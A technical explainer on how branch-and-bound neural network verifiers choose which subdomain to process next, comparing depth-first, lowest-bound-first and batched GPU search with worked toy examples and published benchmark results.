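# Node selection, pruning and early termination in neural network verification search

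## How a branch-and-bound verifier searches

Neural network verification means trying to prove that a statement about a trained network holds for every input in some region. For an image classifier, a typical statement is that the network labels a particular photograph correctly and keeps that label under any change of at most some small amount ε to each pixel. A verifier is a program that takes the network, the region and the statement and tries to prove or disprove the statement. Given enough time, a complete verifier always returns either a proof or a counterexample, which is an input in the region that violates the statement. An incomplete verifier is usually faster but sometimes returns no answer.

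Most complete verifiers use branch and bound, a method from mathematical optimisation that dates to 1960. The verifier splits the problem into pieces and computes, for each piece, a guaranteed limit on how badly the network can behave there. It discards the pieces where this limit is enough to prove the property being verified, and splits the rest further. It must repeatedly choose which unfinished piece to work on next. On hard problems the number of unfinished pieces can grow very large, and the choice can determine whether the verifier reaches an answer before time runs out.

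Branch and bound dominates current practice. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen tools in the latest edition of the field's annual contest. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with fast bounds computed on graphics processors (GPUs), and the tools in second and third place, Vibecheck and PyRAT, also use branch and bound. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, takes its design from satisfiability solvers, which also split a problem into cases. Each contest instance consists of a network, a property and a timeout. A tool gets ten points for a correct proof or counterexample and none for a timeout, and it loses 150 for a wrong answer. The timeouts of all 3,618 instances add up to 147.5 hours, an average of about two and a half minutes each. There is no bonus for speed, so a better search order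 improves a tool's score only when it produces an answer within the time limit.

### The problem in standard form

Let C be the set of allowed inputs, and let f be a function that maps each input to a number. The property holds if f(x) > 0 for every x in C. For the image classifier, f(x) is the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels.

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) shows how to reduce a large family of properties to checking whether a single network output is positive. For a linear inequality cᵀz > b on the network's outputs z, adding a final layer with weights c and bias −b makes the network output the margin cᵀz − b, which is positive exactly when the property holds. Several inequalities can be combined by taking the smallest of their margins if they are joined by "and", or the largest if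 they are joined by "or". A few extra layers can compute either one.

Everything then depends on the sign of the minimum of f over C. If the minimum is positive, the property is true, and the minimum is the margin by which it is true. If the minimum is 0 or less, the input that attains it is a counterexample. An instance that ends in a proof is a certified instance, and one that ends in a real counterexample is a falsified instance. (Authors who come from satisfiability solving ask whether a counterexample exists, so they write UNSAT for the certified case and SAT for the falsified one.)

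Finding the sign is hard because f is not convex. Gradient descent can find a low point, but it can't establish whether a lower one exists elsewhere. For networks with piecewise-linear units the problem is NP-complete, a fact Shmuel and Katz (2026) use in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* to help explain why verifiers scale poorly.

### Splitting

The networks considered here are non-linear because of their ReLUs (rectified linear units), which compute ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), passing a positive input through unchanged and replacing a negative one with 0. A ReLU is the identity if z is never negative in the input region, and the constant 0 if z is never positive. Only an unstable ReLU, whose input can take either sign, is non-linear in the region, so the verifier splits it into two cases. It makes one copy of the problem with the extra constraint z ≥ 0 (the ReLU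 is on) and another with z < 0 (the ReLU is off). Every input falls under one of the two, so proving both copies proves the original. Each copy is a subdomain, which consists of the input region and the split constraints added so far. Many papers say "subproblem" or "node" instead, because repeated splitting produces a tree with the original problem at its root.

Once a verifier has split every unstable ReLU, f is linear on the remaining region, and a linear program finds its minimum exactly. Splitting every unstable ReLU in every branch is impractical, even for small networks. Those in ACAS Xu, a standard benchmark drawn from aircraft collision avoidance, have six layers of 50 ReLUs, and these 300 ReLUs allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off.

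A verifier can also split the input region itself, such as by halving the range of one input. *Closing the Loop* (2026) covers both options by defining a subdomain as part of the input region together with a set of ReLUs whose phases are fixed. Input splitting works well when there are few inputs. On ACAS Xu, which has five, the best input-splitting method of Bunel and colleagues solved 98.4% of the properties within an hour each. Reluplex, an earlier verifier that splits ReLUs, solved 79.3% in two hours, although it ran on a slower linear-programming solver. Halving the range of one pixel achieves little when there are thousands, so *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) splits only ReLUs. The branching rule chooses which ReLU or input dimension to split within a given subdomain, which is a separate choice from which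 subdomain to process next.

### Lower bounds

To discard a subdomain without splitting it all the way down, the verifier needs a lower bound, a number that is provably no greater than the smallest value of f on that subdomain. If the lower bound is above 0, the subdomain is safe.

Lower bounds come from relaxations, which are easier problems that allow everything the real network can do and some things it cannot. The crudest is interval arithmetic, which tracks the smallest and largest value of each unit and ignores that units share inputs. A tighter relaxation, now standard, bounds each unstable ReLU with straight lines. If its input z ranges over [l, u] with l < 0 < u, then ReLU(z) lies below the chord u(z − l)/(u − l) and above the line αz, for any slope α between 0 and 1. A linear-programming solver can minimise f under such constraints, but it is slow and hard to run in parallel. Bound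 propagation instead passes linear or interval bounds through the network layer by layer, which suits a GPU. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) replaced most solver calls with bound propagation and ran about 30 times faster than a basic solver-based verifier.

The change of bounding method also let verifiers search many more branches. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared verifiers on 100 properties of a small image classifier, with a one-hour limit per property. A solver-based verifier took 2,368 seconds on average and explored about 1,000 branches, while the paper's own verifier took 118 seconds and explored about 208,000. A poor search order wastes some solver calls when there are a thousand subdomains, and with two hundred thousand, keeping track of the open ones also adds overhead.

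A lower bound below 0 doesn't settle whether the property holds, because it may come from behaviour that only the relaxation allows. Splitting removes some of this slack, so bounds tend to rise down the tree. They can also fall, because α,β-CROWN optimises the slopes α for each subdomain, and the relaxation after a split need not sit inside the one before it. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, recorded α,β-CROWN's search trees on five networks and found that the bound stayed the same or rose in 96.6% to 99.9% of parent-to-child steps, depending on the network.

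### The loop

Bunel and colleagues described one algorithm that includes several earlier verifiers as special cases. In its general form, it computes the minimum of f to within a small tolerance. It stores a list of open subdomains with their lower bounds, along with the smallest value of f found so far at any actual input. This value is the global upper bound, which starts at infinity. The algorithm then repeats five steps.

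1. Pick an open subdomain and take it off the list.
2. Split it into smaller subdomains that do not overlap and together cover it.
3. Bound each new subdomain, from below with a relaxation and from above by running some concrete input through the network.
4. Discard every subdomain whose lower bound exceeds the global upper bound, because the minimum cannot be there. Put the other new subdomains on the list.
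5. Stop when the smallest lower bound on the list comes within the tolerance of the global upper bound.

The list, called the frontier, contains the subdomains that the verifier has created but not yet discarded or split. Pruning means discarding a subdomain without splitting it further. The rule used in step 1 is the visiting order, also commonly called node selection or search strategy.

Any input can be used to compute the upper bound in step 3. Bunel and colleagues either sampled inputs at random or took the point that minimized the relaxation. That point is only a candidate counterexample. If the real network satisfies the property there, the counterexample is spurious and the search continues.

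A verifier needs only the sign of the minimum, so Bunel and colleagues set the global upper bound to 0 at the start. Step 4 then discards a subdomain as soon as its lower bound is above 0. If the verifier finds an input with f at or below 0, it has a counterexample and can stop. If the frontier becomes empty, the property is true.

The fixed threshold changes how visiting order affects the search. In ordinary optimisation, finding a good input early lowers the threshold, which lets the algorithm prune subdomains in other parts of the tree. In verification the threshold is fixed at zero, so finding an input with f = 0.3 doesn't help prune any subdomains, while finding one with f = −0.3 ends the run.

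### A network with two ReLUs

A very small network, adapted from a toy example of Bunel and colleagues, is enough to run the loop by hand. The inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie in [−2, 2]. Write s for their sum x₁ + x₂. The network computes

a = max(s, 0), b = max(−s − 1, 0), y = −a − b.

Both ReLUs are off for s between −1 and 0, so y is 0 there. Outside that interval, y falls to −4 at s = 4 and to −3 at s = −4. The true minimum is therefore −4, at the input (2, 2).

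We can now bound y with plain intervals. The sum s lies in [−4, 4], so a lies in [0, 4]. The input of the other ReLU, −s − 1, lies in [−5, 3], so b lies in [0, 3]. So y is at least −4 − 3 = −7. No input comes near −7, because a = 4 needs s = 4 and b = 3 needs s = −4. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic bounds a and b separately, even though both depend on s.

Splitting first on a, and then splitting the "a on" half on b, gives these subdomains:

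| Subdomain | Constraints on s | Interval lower bound on y | Smallest real value of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | none | −7 | −4, at (2, 2) |
| a off | s < 0 | −3 | −3, at (−2, −2) |
| a on | s ≥ 0 | −7 | −4, at (2, 2) |
| a on, b off | s ≥ 0 and s > −1 | −4 | −4, at (2, 2) |
| a on, b on | s ≥ 0 and s ≤ −1 | −7 | none: no input qualifies |

The bound for "a on" does not use the fact that s ≥ 0 forces b to be 0. The interval computation works out the range of b from the ranges of x₁ and x₂, which the split on a did not change. More sophisticated bound propagation methods can have the same gap. Wang and colleagues give an example with two inputs x and y in [−1, 1]: earlier methods bound x + y by [−2, 2] and cannot use a constraint such as x − y ≥ 0 from splitting another ReLU.

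The first example is the property "y is above −5", which is true. In standard form f = y + 5, so every bound in the table goes up by 5. The root has a bound of −2 and needs splitting. "a off" has a bound of 2 and is pruned. "a on" has a bound of −2, and splitting it gives 1 for "b off", which is also pruned, and −2 for "b on", which remains on the frontier with no ReLU left to split. This last subdomain is infeasible, meaning that no input satisfies all its constraints together, so the verifier has already accounted for every input in the square. However, the subdomain stays open until a test detects that it is empty.

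Xu and colleagues concluded that, in general, branch and bound with correct bounds never proves a false property, but is not complete unless something also checks for empty subdomains. Without that check, a verifier can even return a wrong answer. In the version of the loop that Ren and colleagues print, the algorithm returns "false" when it finds a negative bound with all ReLUs fixed. This is fine if the bounding method is exact at that point, as a linear program is. With the interval bounds above, the algorithm would declare a true property false because of an empty subdomain.

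The property "y is above −3.5" is false, and (2, 2) is a witness. Here f = y + 3.5. The subdomain "a off" has a lower bound of 0.5, so the verifier prunes it. Splitting "a on" leaves two subdomains on the frontier, "b off" with a lower bound of −0.5 and "b on" with a lower bound of −3.5. The inputs that violate the property fill only 1/128 of the square, so a verifier that tries a few random inputs may well reach this point without finding one. The witness is in "b off", but a rule that selects the subdomain with the lowest bound picks "b on", which is empty, because the relaxation is loosest there.

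The example is deliberately crude. With the chord relaxation in place of intervals, a is at most (s + 4)/2 and b is at most 3(4 − s)/8, which gives y ≥ −3.5 − s/8 and hence y ≥ −4 at the root. This bound is exact and proves that y is above −5 without any splitting. On networks of realistic size, the better relaxations also leave gaps, and Wang and colleagues report that bound propagation without split constraints fails to detect many infeasible subdomains. Experiments are needed to determine how often such subdomains misdirect a real search, since this example has only two ReLUs.

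### Which subdomain comes next

Bunel and colleagues' algorithm does not specify which subdomain to pick in step 1. In their experiments, they picked the one with the smallest lower bound. They found that several earlier methods, including Reluplex and Planet, had no deliberate order and worked through whatever subdomains remained. In code, the data structure that holds the subdomains can determine the order. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, write the loop with a stack, which returns the newest subdomain first, and note in a comment that a priority queue would give best-first order. A first-in-first-out queue returns the oldest open subdomain first, which gives breadth-first order.

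Sources differ on the default search order. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) describe existing branch and bound as breadth-first, or "first come, first served", and criticise it as naive. Both cite Bunel and colleagues for the method, but Bunel and colleagues did not use that order in their experiments. A speedup over "classic" branch and bound therefore means little unless the reader knows which order the baseline used.

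There are three competing approaches to choosing which subdomain to process next. Depth-first search takes the most recently created subdomain, which keeps the frontier small. It follows satisfiability solvers, the model for NeuralSAT in Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*. Lowest-bound-first search takes the subdomain furthest from being proved safe, or a batch of such subdomains on a GPU. Optimisers call this best-first search, while some verification papers call it worst-first. Counterexample-guided search, the approach of Fukuda, Zhang and their colleagues, takes the subdomain that a score rates most likely to contain a counterexample, since finding a single real one ends the run.

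## The case for depth-first search

If a property is true, the verifier has to rule out a counterexample everywhere in the input region, so every visiting order processes the same tree, given the same splits and bounds. The order can still affect how much computation each subdomain needs, and that is the best argument for depth-first search. Each subdomain it visits usually differs only slightly from the previous one, so the solver can reuse most of its earlier work. Depth-first search also has few open subdomains to store.

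The method comes from satisfiability (SAT) solvers, programs that look for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Modern SAT solvers descend from DPLL, an algorithm that Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland introduced in the early 1960s. Verifiers use an extension, DPLL(T), in which a second solver checks whether the chosen values are consistent with a mathematical theory (the T). In a neural network verifier, the true-or-false variables record which ReLUs are on, and the second solver handles the linear arithmetic.

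### Decide, propagate, backtrack

A solver of this kind searches for a counterexample by repeating four steps, and it proves the property by showing that none exists.

1. Decide: choose a ReLU whose phase is still open and guess that it is on, or that it is off.
2. Propagate: work out which other phases the guess forces.
3. Check: test whether the relaxation still allows a counterexample. If it does, go back to step 1. If every phase is fixed and the resulting linear program has a solution, that solution is a real counterexample.
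4. Backtrack: if there is a contradiction, undo the latest guess and everything that followed from it, then take the opposite phase. If both phases have failed, return to the guess before. When there is no guess left to flip, the property is true.

The fourth step makes the search depth-first because the solver stays inside a subtree until it has refuted all of it. The frontier consists of the untried alternatives along the current path.

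Propagation can make splits unnecessary. In the two-ReLU network above, turning a on forces b off, so a solver that makes this inference never creates the empty subdomain "a on, b on". Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, finds such consequences by passing bounds through the network. This takes time proportional to the network's size and is much faster than solving a linear program. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, derive bounds from the linear equations instead. On the ACAS Xu networks, they found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often fixed all the others.

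Duong and colleagues work through a complete run on another small network. The inputs are x₁ in [−1, 1] and x₂ in [−2, 2], and the network computes

x₃ = max(−0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, 0), x₄ = max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0), x₅ = −x₃ + x₄ − 1.

The property to verify is that x₅ never exceeds 0. At the start the solver can only show that x₅ ≤ 1, so it first tries the case where x₄ is off. Then x₅ = −x₃ − 1, which is at most −1, so this case has no counterexample. The solver backtracks and turns x₄ on. This adds the constraint x₁ + x₂ > 1, which forces x₃ to be at least 0.5, so x₃ must be on too. The whole network is now linear, with x₅ = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 3. Its largest value is −0.5, so this case has no counterexample either. The solver has therefore proved the property by splitting one of the two ReLUs.

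Backtracking can also skip levels. Katz and colleagues describe a solver that makes eight nested splits and then finds a contradiction caused by the fifth. It can undo splits eight, seven and six at once, without trying their other phases. Solvers can also store the reason for a contradiction as a learned clause. *PICID* (2025) does this using proofs from the verifier Marabou.

### What the solver can reuse

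Suppose the solver has fixed 50 phases. Going one level deeper adds one constraint and its consequences, and backtracking one level reverses one constraint. A rule that jumps to a distant part of the tree may have to replace all 50 constraints. Searches do reach this depth in practice. On one ACAS Xu property, Katz and colleagues recorded 548,496 splits over about 50 hours, with at most 50 nested at any time.

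Small changes help a solver that uses the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a table of equations, the tableau, that expresses some variables in terms of the others. It moves towards a solution by pivoting, which swaps a variable from one group with a variable from the other. Katz and colleagues note that a large network can require millions of pivots. If a split changes only the bounds on variables, the equations stay valid and the solver can continue from its current tableau.

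*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to split and backtrack without adding equations. For a ReLU y = max(z, 0), the solver adds one variable t = y − z at the start, with t ≥ 0. "On" then means t ≤ 0, and "off" means y ≤ 0. The solver keeps bounds and phases in data structures that automatically save their state when the search goes down a level and restore it when the search comes back up. In Wu and colleagues' measurements, avoiding new equations cut the simplex engine's running time by more than half.

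This is good evidence that rebuilding solver state is slow, but weaker evidence for depth-first search, because both versions of Marabou in the comparison backtrack. A verifier that visits subdomains in a different order could store a tableau with each open subdomain, though this would use more memory. A verifier that uses only bound propagation has no tableau to save, although it can still start from the bounds it computed for the parent.

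### Which verifiers search depth-first

Reluplex and Ehlers's solver Planet both search depth-first because of how they backtrack, although Bunel and colleagues found no deliberate order in either. When Reluplex finds a contradiction, it undoes one or more of its latest splits. Planet, a modified version of the SAT solver MiniSat, inverts its latest choice when that choice fails.

Reluplex and Planet differ in how soon they can report a counterexample. Reluplex keeps a trial value for every variable and repairs the ReLUs that these values violate. In the experiments it split a ReLU only after five repairs, so it can find a counterexample while many phases are still unassigned. Bunel and colleagues point out that Planet reports one only after assigning every phase.

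Marabou began as a reimplementation of Reluplex and still works by backtracking. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) identifies the component that handles both case splitting and backtracking in Marabou's tree search. Wu and colleagues describe the 2024 version as a DPLL(T) procedure that saves and restores search states. This design makes the search depth-first without an explicit rule for ranking subdomains.

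NeuralSAT also started out with depth-first search. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) depicts NeuralSAT's search frontier as a single state. The paper also presents an extension, VeriStable, which is no longer strictly depth-first because it replaces backtracking with a step that selects several open branches and processes them in parallel.

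ReluVal and Neurify, two other early verifiers, are harder to classify. Bunel and colleagues report that they have no specific search strategy and enumerate their subproblems. That description fits a stack and a queue equally well.

### The trap

The main objection to depth-first search is that one bad early guess can commit the solver to a large subtree with no counterexample in it. Here is a small example. The verifier splits the root into A and B. There is no counterexample in A, but its lower bound is −0.7, and each further split raises the bound by only 0.2 in both children. The verifier can discard nothing in A until it has split four levels down:

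| Splits below A | Subdomains at this level | Lower bound of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.7 |
| 1 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 8 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.1 (safe) |

B has two children. The first is safe, and the verifier finds a counterexample as soon as it bounds the second.

A depth-first search that enters A first processes all 31 subdomains there, then B and its safe child, and finds the counterexample at the 34th subdomain. Breadth-first search finds it at the sixth. If depth-first search happens to enter B first, it finds the counterexample at the third.

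The gap grows quickly as each split improves the bound less. If each split raises the bound by 0.04 instead of 0.2, A's subtree extends 18 levels below A and contains 524,287 subdomains. At the speed of Wang and colleagues' GPU verifier, processing them would take about five minutes, twice the average timeout at VNN-COMP 2026.

Something like this may have happened to Reluplex. One of the ACAS Xu properties that Katz and colleagues tested was false, and Reluplex took 116,697 splits and about 11 hours to find the counterexample. The search never went deeper than 69 splits, so nearly all of its splits were in subtrees that it refuted and left. Another property was false on 35 networks, and Reluplex averaged only about 8,100 splits on those. We can't tell from these totals whether a different order would have found the hard counterexample sooner.

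The trap does no harm when the property is true, because the verifier must refute A's subtree anyway. A bad choice of which ReLU to split, however, can enlarge the tree for every visiting order, whether the property is true or false.

### Ways out

The remedy that takes the least work is to choose more carefully which child to enter first. The early solvers did little to guide this choice. NeuralSAT picks the phase at random. Planet has a separate variable for each phase and always tries "true" first, so the rule that selects the variable also selects the phase.

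Polarity is one possible guide to which child to enter first. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2020) defines it as (l + u)/(u − l) for a ReLU with input range [l, u]. A ReLU with range [−1, 9] has polarity 0.8, and its "off" case is probably much easier to settle than its "on" case. The paper uses polarity to choose which ReLU to split, preferring values near 0 because the two cases are then likely to be similar in difficulty. Polarity could support entering either child first. In the example, the "on" case covers more of the range and may be likelier to contain a counterexample, but the solver loses less time if it tries the easy case first and finds nothing.

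Extra computation near the root can also help. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had Marabou simulate two levels of splits before each decision in the first five levels of the search. Runtime fell from 538 seconds to 66 on one hard instance but rose from 0.2 seconds to 2.5 on an easy one. Lookahead improves the choice of which ReLU to split without changing the order in which nodes are visited.

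NeuralSAT restarts its search after a set number of subdomains (such as 300) or a set time (such as 50 seconds), erasing all its decisions and trying a different sequence of splits. It keeps its learned clauses, so it doesn't have to refute the same combinations again. Duong and colleagues found that clause learning and restarts together let NeuralSAT verify 53% more problems on a hard benchmark. They argue that restarts are unlikely to help a verifier that learns no clauses, because nothing carries over to the next attempt.

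I think that argument is right for true properties but too strong for false ones. In the larger version of the tree above, a solver that chooses between A and B by a coin toss and never restarts visits about 262,000 subdomains on average before it finds the counterexample. If it restarts after every ten subdomains and tosses again, the average is 13, even though it keeps no information between restarts. This example favours restarts because the counterexample is only two levels down. A deeper one would need a longer limit, and a solver without learned clauses must increase the limit over time to finish a proof.

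Marabou can instead divide the problem among several workers. In the split-and-conquer algorithm of Wu and colleagues, the verifier partitions the problem and puts the parts in a queue, each with a time budget. A worker takes the part at the front and runs the ordinary solver on it. If the budget runs out, the verifier partitions that part again and puts the new pieces at the back of the queue with a larger budget. The search is therefore depth-first within each part and first-in-first-out between parts. In the example, even a single worker will reach B if A is hopeless.

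The drawback is that most of the work in a call that times out is wasted, including the solver state it built up. Wu and colleagues prove a bound on this waste. Suppose the verifier splits the original problem, and each part that times out, into N pieces. If the property is true and t calls time out, the verifier makes Nt + 1 calls in total, including the one on the original problem, so fewer than 1 call in N times out. But the share of time lost can be higher, because a call that times out always uses its whole time budget.

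Uneven splits also reduce the benefit. Two workers need 300 seconds to finish parts that take 10 and 300 seconds, but only 160 seconds to finish parts that take 150 and 160, although the total work is the same. Marabou used split-and-conquer in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024). It also has a mode in which every worker works on the whole problem with a different random seed, so one worker's unlucky guesses need not delay the others.

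VeriStable goes further, since its workers share one search tree and can process both children of a split at once. Duong and colleagues report that it solved 12 times as many problems as NeuralSAT. VeriStable also added restarts and a new method for detecting ReLUs whose phase is already settled, so this figure does not isolate the effect of giving up strict depth-first order.

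## The case for taking the lowest lower bound first, in batches

Lowest-bound-first search jumps around the tree, so it loses much of the saved solver state that makes depth-first search attractive. But when the task is to find a minimum, it needs the fewest splits of any visiting order. The jumps take little extra computation in verifiers that run on graphics processors, because bound propagation has no simplex tableau to rebuild. These verifiers can also process hundreds of open subdomains at once, so the visiting order often makes little difference.

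### The argument from optimisation

Suppose the task is to find f\*, the exact minimum of f. An algorithm can discard a subdomain only when its lower bound is at least as high as the value of f at some input already found. That value is never below f\*, so every algorithm must split any subdomain whose lower bound is below f\*.

Lowest-bound-first search makes almost no avoidable splits. Until the search finds the minimum, f\*, some open subdomain contains that minimum and has a lower bound of at most f\*. The search always picks the open subdomain with the lowest bound, so the one it splits also has a bound of at most f\*. Once it has found the minimum, it can discard every subdomain with a bound of f\* or more. The only splits it might have avoided are those of subdomains whose bound equals f\* exactly.

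Suppose the root has a lower bound of 0 and splits into A, with a bound of 3, and B, with a bound of 1. The true minimum is 2 and lies in B, and the best input found so far gives 5. A depth-first search that enters A first can't discard it, because 3 is less than 5. If it has to split A and both of A's children before every bound there reaches 5, and then splits B and finds the minimum, it makes five splits in total, including the root. Lowest-bound-first search splits the root and then B, finds the input with value 2, and discards A without splitting it. It makes only the two splits that any order would need.

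The argument assumes that the tree is the same whatever order the verifier searches it in, so the bound on a subdomain can't depend on what the verifier did elsewhere. Some recent verifiers break this assumption. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) turns each subdomain proven safe into a constraint that may tighten bounds elsewhere in the tree. The order in which the verifier proves subdomains safe then affects the bounds it computes later.

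Lower bounds must also never decrease from parent to child. Otherwise a parent with a bound above f\* can have a child with a bound below f\*, and an algorithm can avoid the child by discarding the parent. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) treats this property as guaranteed, but Ren and colleagues found that it fails in a small share of steps in α,β-CROWN. The verifier can fix this by keeping the higher of the two bounds, since the parent's lower bound is also valid for the child.

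A more practical limitation is that the argument concerns the number of splits rather than running time. Ferrari and colleagues note that the number of subproblems is often a good approximation of total bounding time. The approximation is poor for a simplex-based solver, which reuses work between neighbouring subdomains, and for a GPU, which bounds 400 subdomains together much faster than one by one.

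Commercial optimisers use this order too, though not at every step. According to FICO's documentation, when its Xpress optimiser backtracks, it chooses the node with the best bound by default. Other options include the deepest, highest, newest or oldest node, or a random one. In neural network verification, *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) left the choice to a function called pick_out and suggested that it could use earlier bound computations, as Bunel and colleagues did in their 2020 experiments.

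Verification compares each bound with 0 instead of with f\*, so taking the lowest lower bound first no longer saves work when the property is true. For true properties, its only advantage is in runs that stop before they finish.

### If the run is cut short

At any point in the search, the smallest lower bound on the frontier is a valid lower bound for the whole problem. Suppose three subdomains are open, with bounds of −0.9, −0.4 and −0.1. The verifier has proved that f is never below −0.9. If it now splits the third subdomain and proves both children safe, the global bound is still −0.9, because only work on the first subdomain can raise it.

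The reasoning about f\* also works for any target v below f\*. To lift the global bound above v, an algorithm must split every subdomain whose bound is v or less, and lowest-bound-first search splits only those subdomains until the global bound passes v. It therefore reaches each target with the fewest possible splits, so whenever the run stops, no other order could have proved a higher global bound with the same number of splits, provided the conditions above hold.

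Taking the loosest bounds first is useful when the answer is a number. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) describes a search for an upper bound on how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. In each round, the algorithm splits a batch of the subdomains with the loosest bounds. It stops at the time limit or when nothing is left to split, and returns the loosest remaining bound. In any other order, it would spend part of its time on subdomains that can't change the result yet.

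*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, from control engineering. It shows how α,β-CROWN can search for the sequence of actions that minimises an objective when a neural network predicts the system's behaviour. Gradient descent may find a good plan, but it doesn't show how much better another could be. The global lower bound limits the possible improvement, so tightening it is useful even if the search never finishes.

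Wang and colleagues also stopped their complete verifier early and used the bound it had reached. They compared it on two image classifiers with SDP-FO, which uses semidefinite programming, a slower method that usually gives tight bounds. Their verifier produced the tighter bound on all 100 test images for each classifier, and took 3 minutes per image against an average of 178 minutes for SDP-FO. This is evidence that a stopped search can be useful, but the experiment did not vary the visiting order, so it does not show whether one order is better than another.

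In a yes-or-no contest such as VNN-COMP, a tighter bound at the timeout earns no points.

### Splitting a batch at a time

In each round, the classical algorithm picks one subdomain, splits it and bounds the two children. GPUs are badly suited to this because they are fast only when they perform the same operation on many pieces of data at once. Xu and colleagues rewrote the loop so that each round handles n subdomains.

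Starting from the whole input region, the verifier repeats these steps:

1. Take n subdomains off the frontier and choose a ReLU to split in each. If fewer than n are open, take them all.
2. Split all of them, which gives 2n new subdomains.
3. Bound all 2n together on the GPU. The verifier improves these bounds with up to ten steps of gradient descent on the slopes α, and stops sooner if a bound passes 0 or no longer improves.
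4. Drop the subdomains that are now proved safe and return the rest to the frontier.
5. Update the global lower and upper bounds, and stop if either one settles the property.

When the frontier grows too long, the verifier switches to a slower linear-programming step. Xu and colleagues do not specify how the verifier ranks subdomains in step 1 when more than n are open, so their results are evidence for batching but not for any particular order.

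They tested the method on three image classifiers, Base, Wide and Deep, with between 3,172 and 6,244 ReLUs each. The batch size was 400 for Base and 200 for the other two. The baseline was BaBSR, a solver-based verifier by Bunel and colleagues that splits one subdomain at a time. Both verifiers used essentially the same rule to choose which ReLU to split, and each had an hour per property. The table gives averages per property.

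| Properties | BaBSR: branches | BaBSR: seconds | Batched verifier: branches | Batched verifier: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, easy | 585 | 523 | 2,589 | 12 |
| Base, medium | 1,471 | 1,335 | 9,233 | 42 |
| Base, hard | 1,843 | 2,875 | 96,755 | 634 |
| Wide | 455 | 3,326 | 53,481 | 375 |
| Deep | 365 | 2,855 | 1,439 | 82 |

On the hard Base properties, the batched verifier explored about 150 branches per second, while BaBSR explored one every second and a half. BaBSR timed out on 35.2% of these properties, so its average branch count partly reflects how far it got in an hour. The batched verifier timed out on 13.0%. If each timeout counts as 3,600 seconds, timeouts account for 468 of the 634 seconds it averaged per property, and the properties it solved took about 190 seconds on average.

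Batching accounts for only part of this speed. With a batch size of 1, Xu and colleagues' verifier was about twice as fast as BaBSR on the hard Base properties, at 1,384 seconds. Batching reduced this to 634 seconds. It helped proportionally more on the easy and medium properties, cutting the average from 94 seconds to 12 and from 362 to 42, respectively. Without slope optimisation, the batched verifier was slightly slower than BaBSR on every set. A GPU can bound many subdomains quickly, but this helps little if the bounds are too loose to discard them.

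Xu and colleagues say that a batch of n subdomains could yield a gain of up to a factor of n, but the largest gain they measured was a factor of about nine, with n at 400. One likely reason for the shortfall is that a search starts with a single open subdomain and needs several rounds before it can fill a batch.

### When the batch holds the whole frontier

As long as the frontier fits into one batch, the verifier splits every open subdomain in every round, so the order in which it ranks them has no effect. The search is then breadth-first, moving down the tree one level at a time.

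This phase lasts longer when the batch size is larger or the verifier discards more subdomains. If it discards none, the frontier doubles each round. With a batch size of 400, the verifier can then process every open subdomain in the first nine rounds, as the frontier grows from 1 to 256. In the tenth round, 512 subdomains are open, so it has to leave some out.

Batch sizes vary. MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions*, the manual page for MATLAB's interface to α,β-CROWN, gives a default of 64. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* reproduces a developers' configuration that splits the input region and uses batches of 1,000. The next table shows how much of the search happens before the order can matter, if the verifier discards nothing.

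| Batch size | Where it comes from | Rounds that process the whole frontier | Subdomains split in those rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | MATLAB default | 7 | 127 |
| 200 | Xu and colleagues, Wide and Deep | 8 | 255 |
| 400 | Xu and colleagues, Base | 9 | 511 |
| 1,000 | ACAS Xu configuration | 10 | 1,023 |

Discarding subdomains makes this phase longer. If 60% of new subdomains survive, the frontier grows by only a fifth each round. A batch of 400 then holds the whole frontier for about 33 rounds, in which the verifier splits roughly 2,000 subdomains. If half or fewer survive, the frontier doesn't grow on average, and the verifier may never have to choose which subdomains to split first. Li and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of subdomains at once. With batches that large, many searches would finish before the order made any difference.

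Searches too small for visiting order to matter can be common. Wang and colleagues verified 100 properties of the Deep network with an average of 41 branches each, so at most 20 of the properties can have needed more than 200 branches. For the other 80 or more, a batch size of 200 would have made every visiting order identical. On the Base network, the average was about 208,000 branches. A batch of 400 is a small part of the frontier on the harder properties there, so the verifier has to choose which branches to process first.

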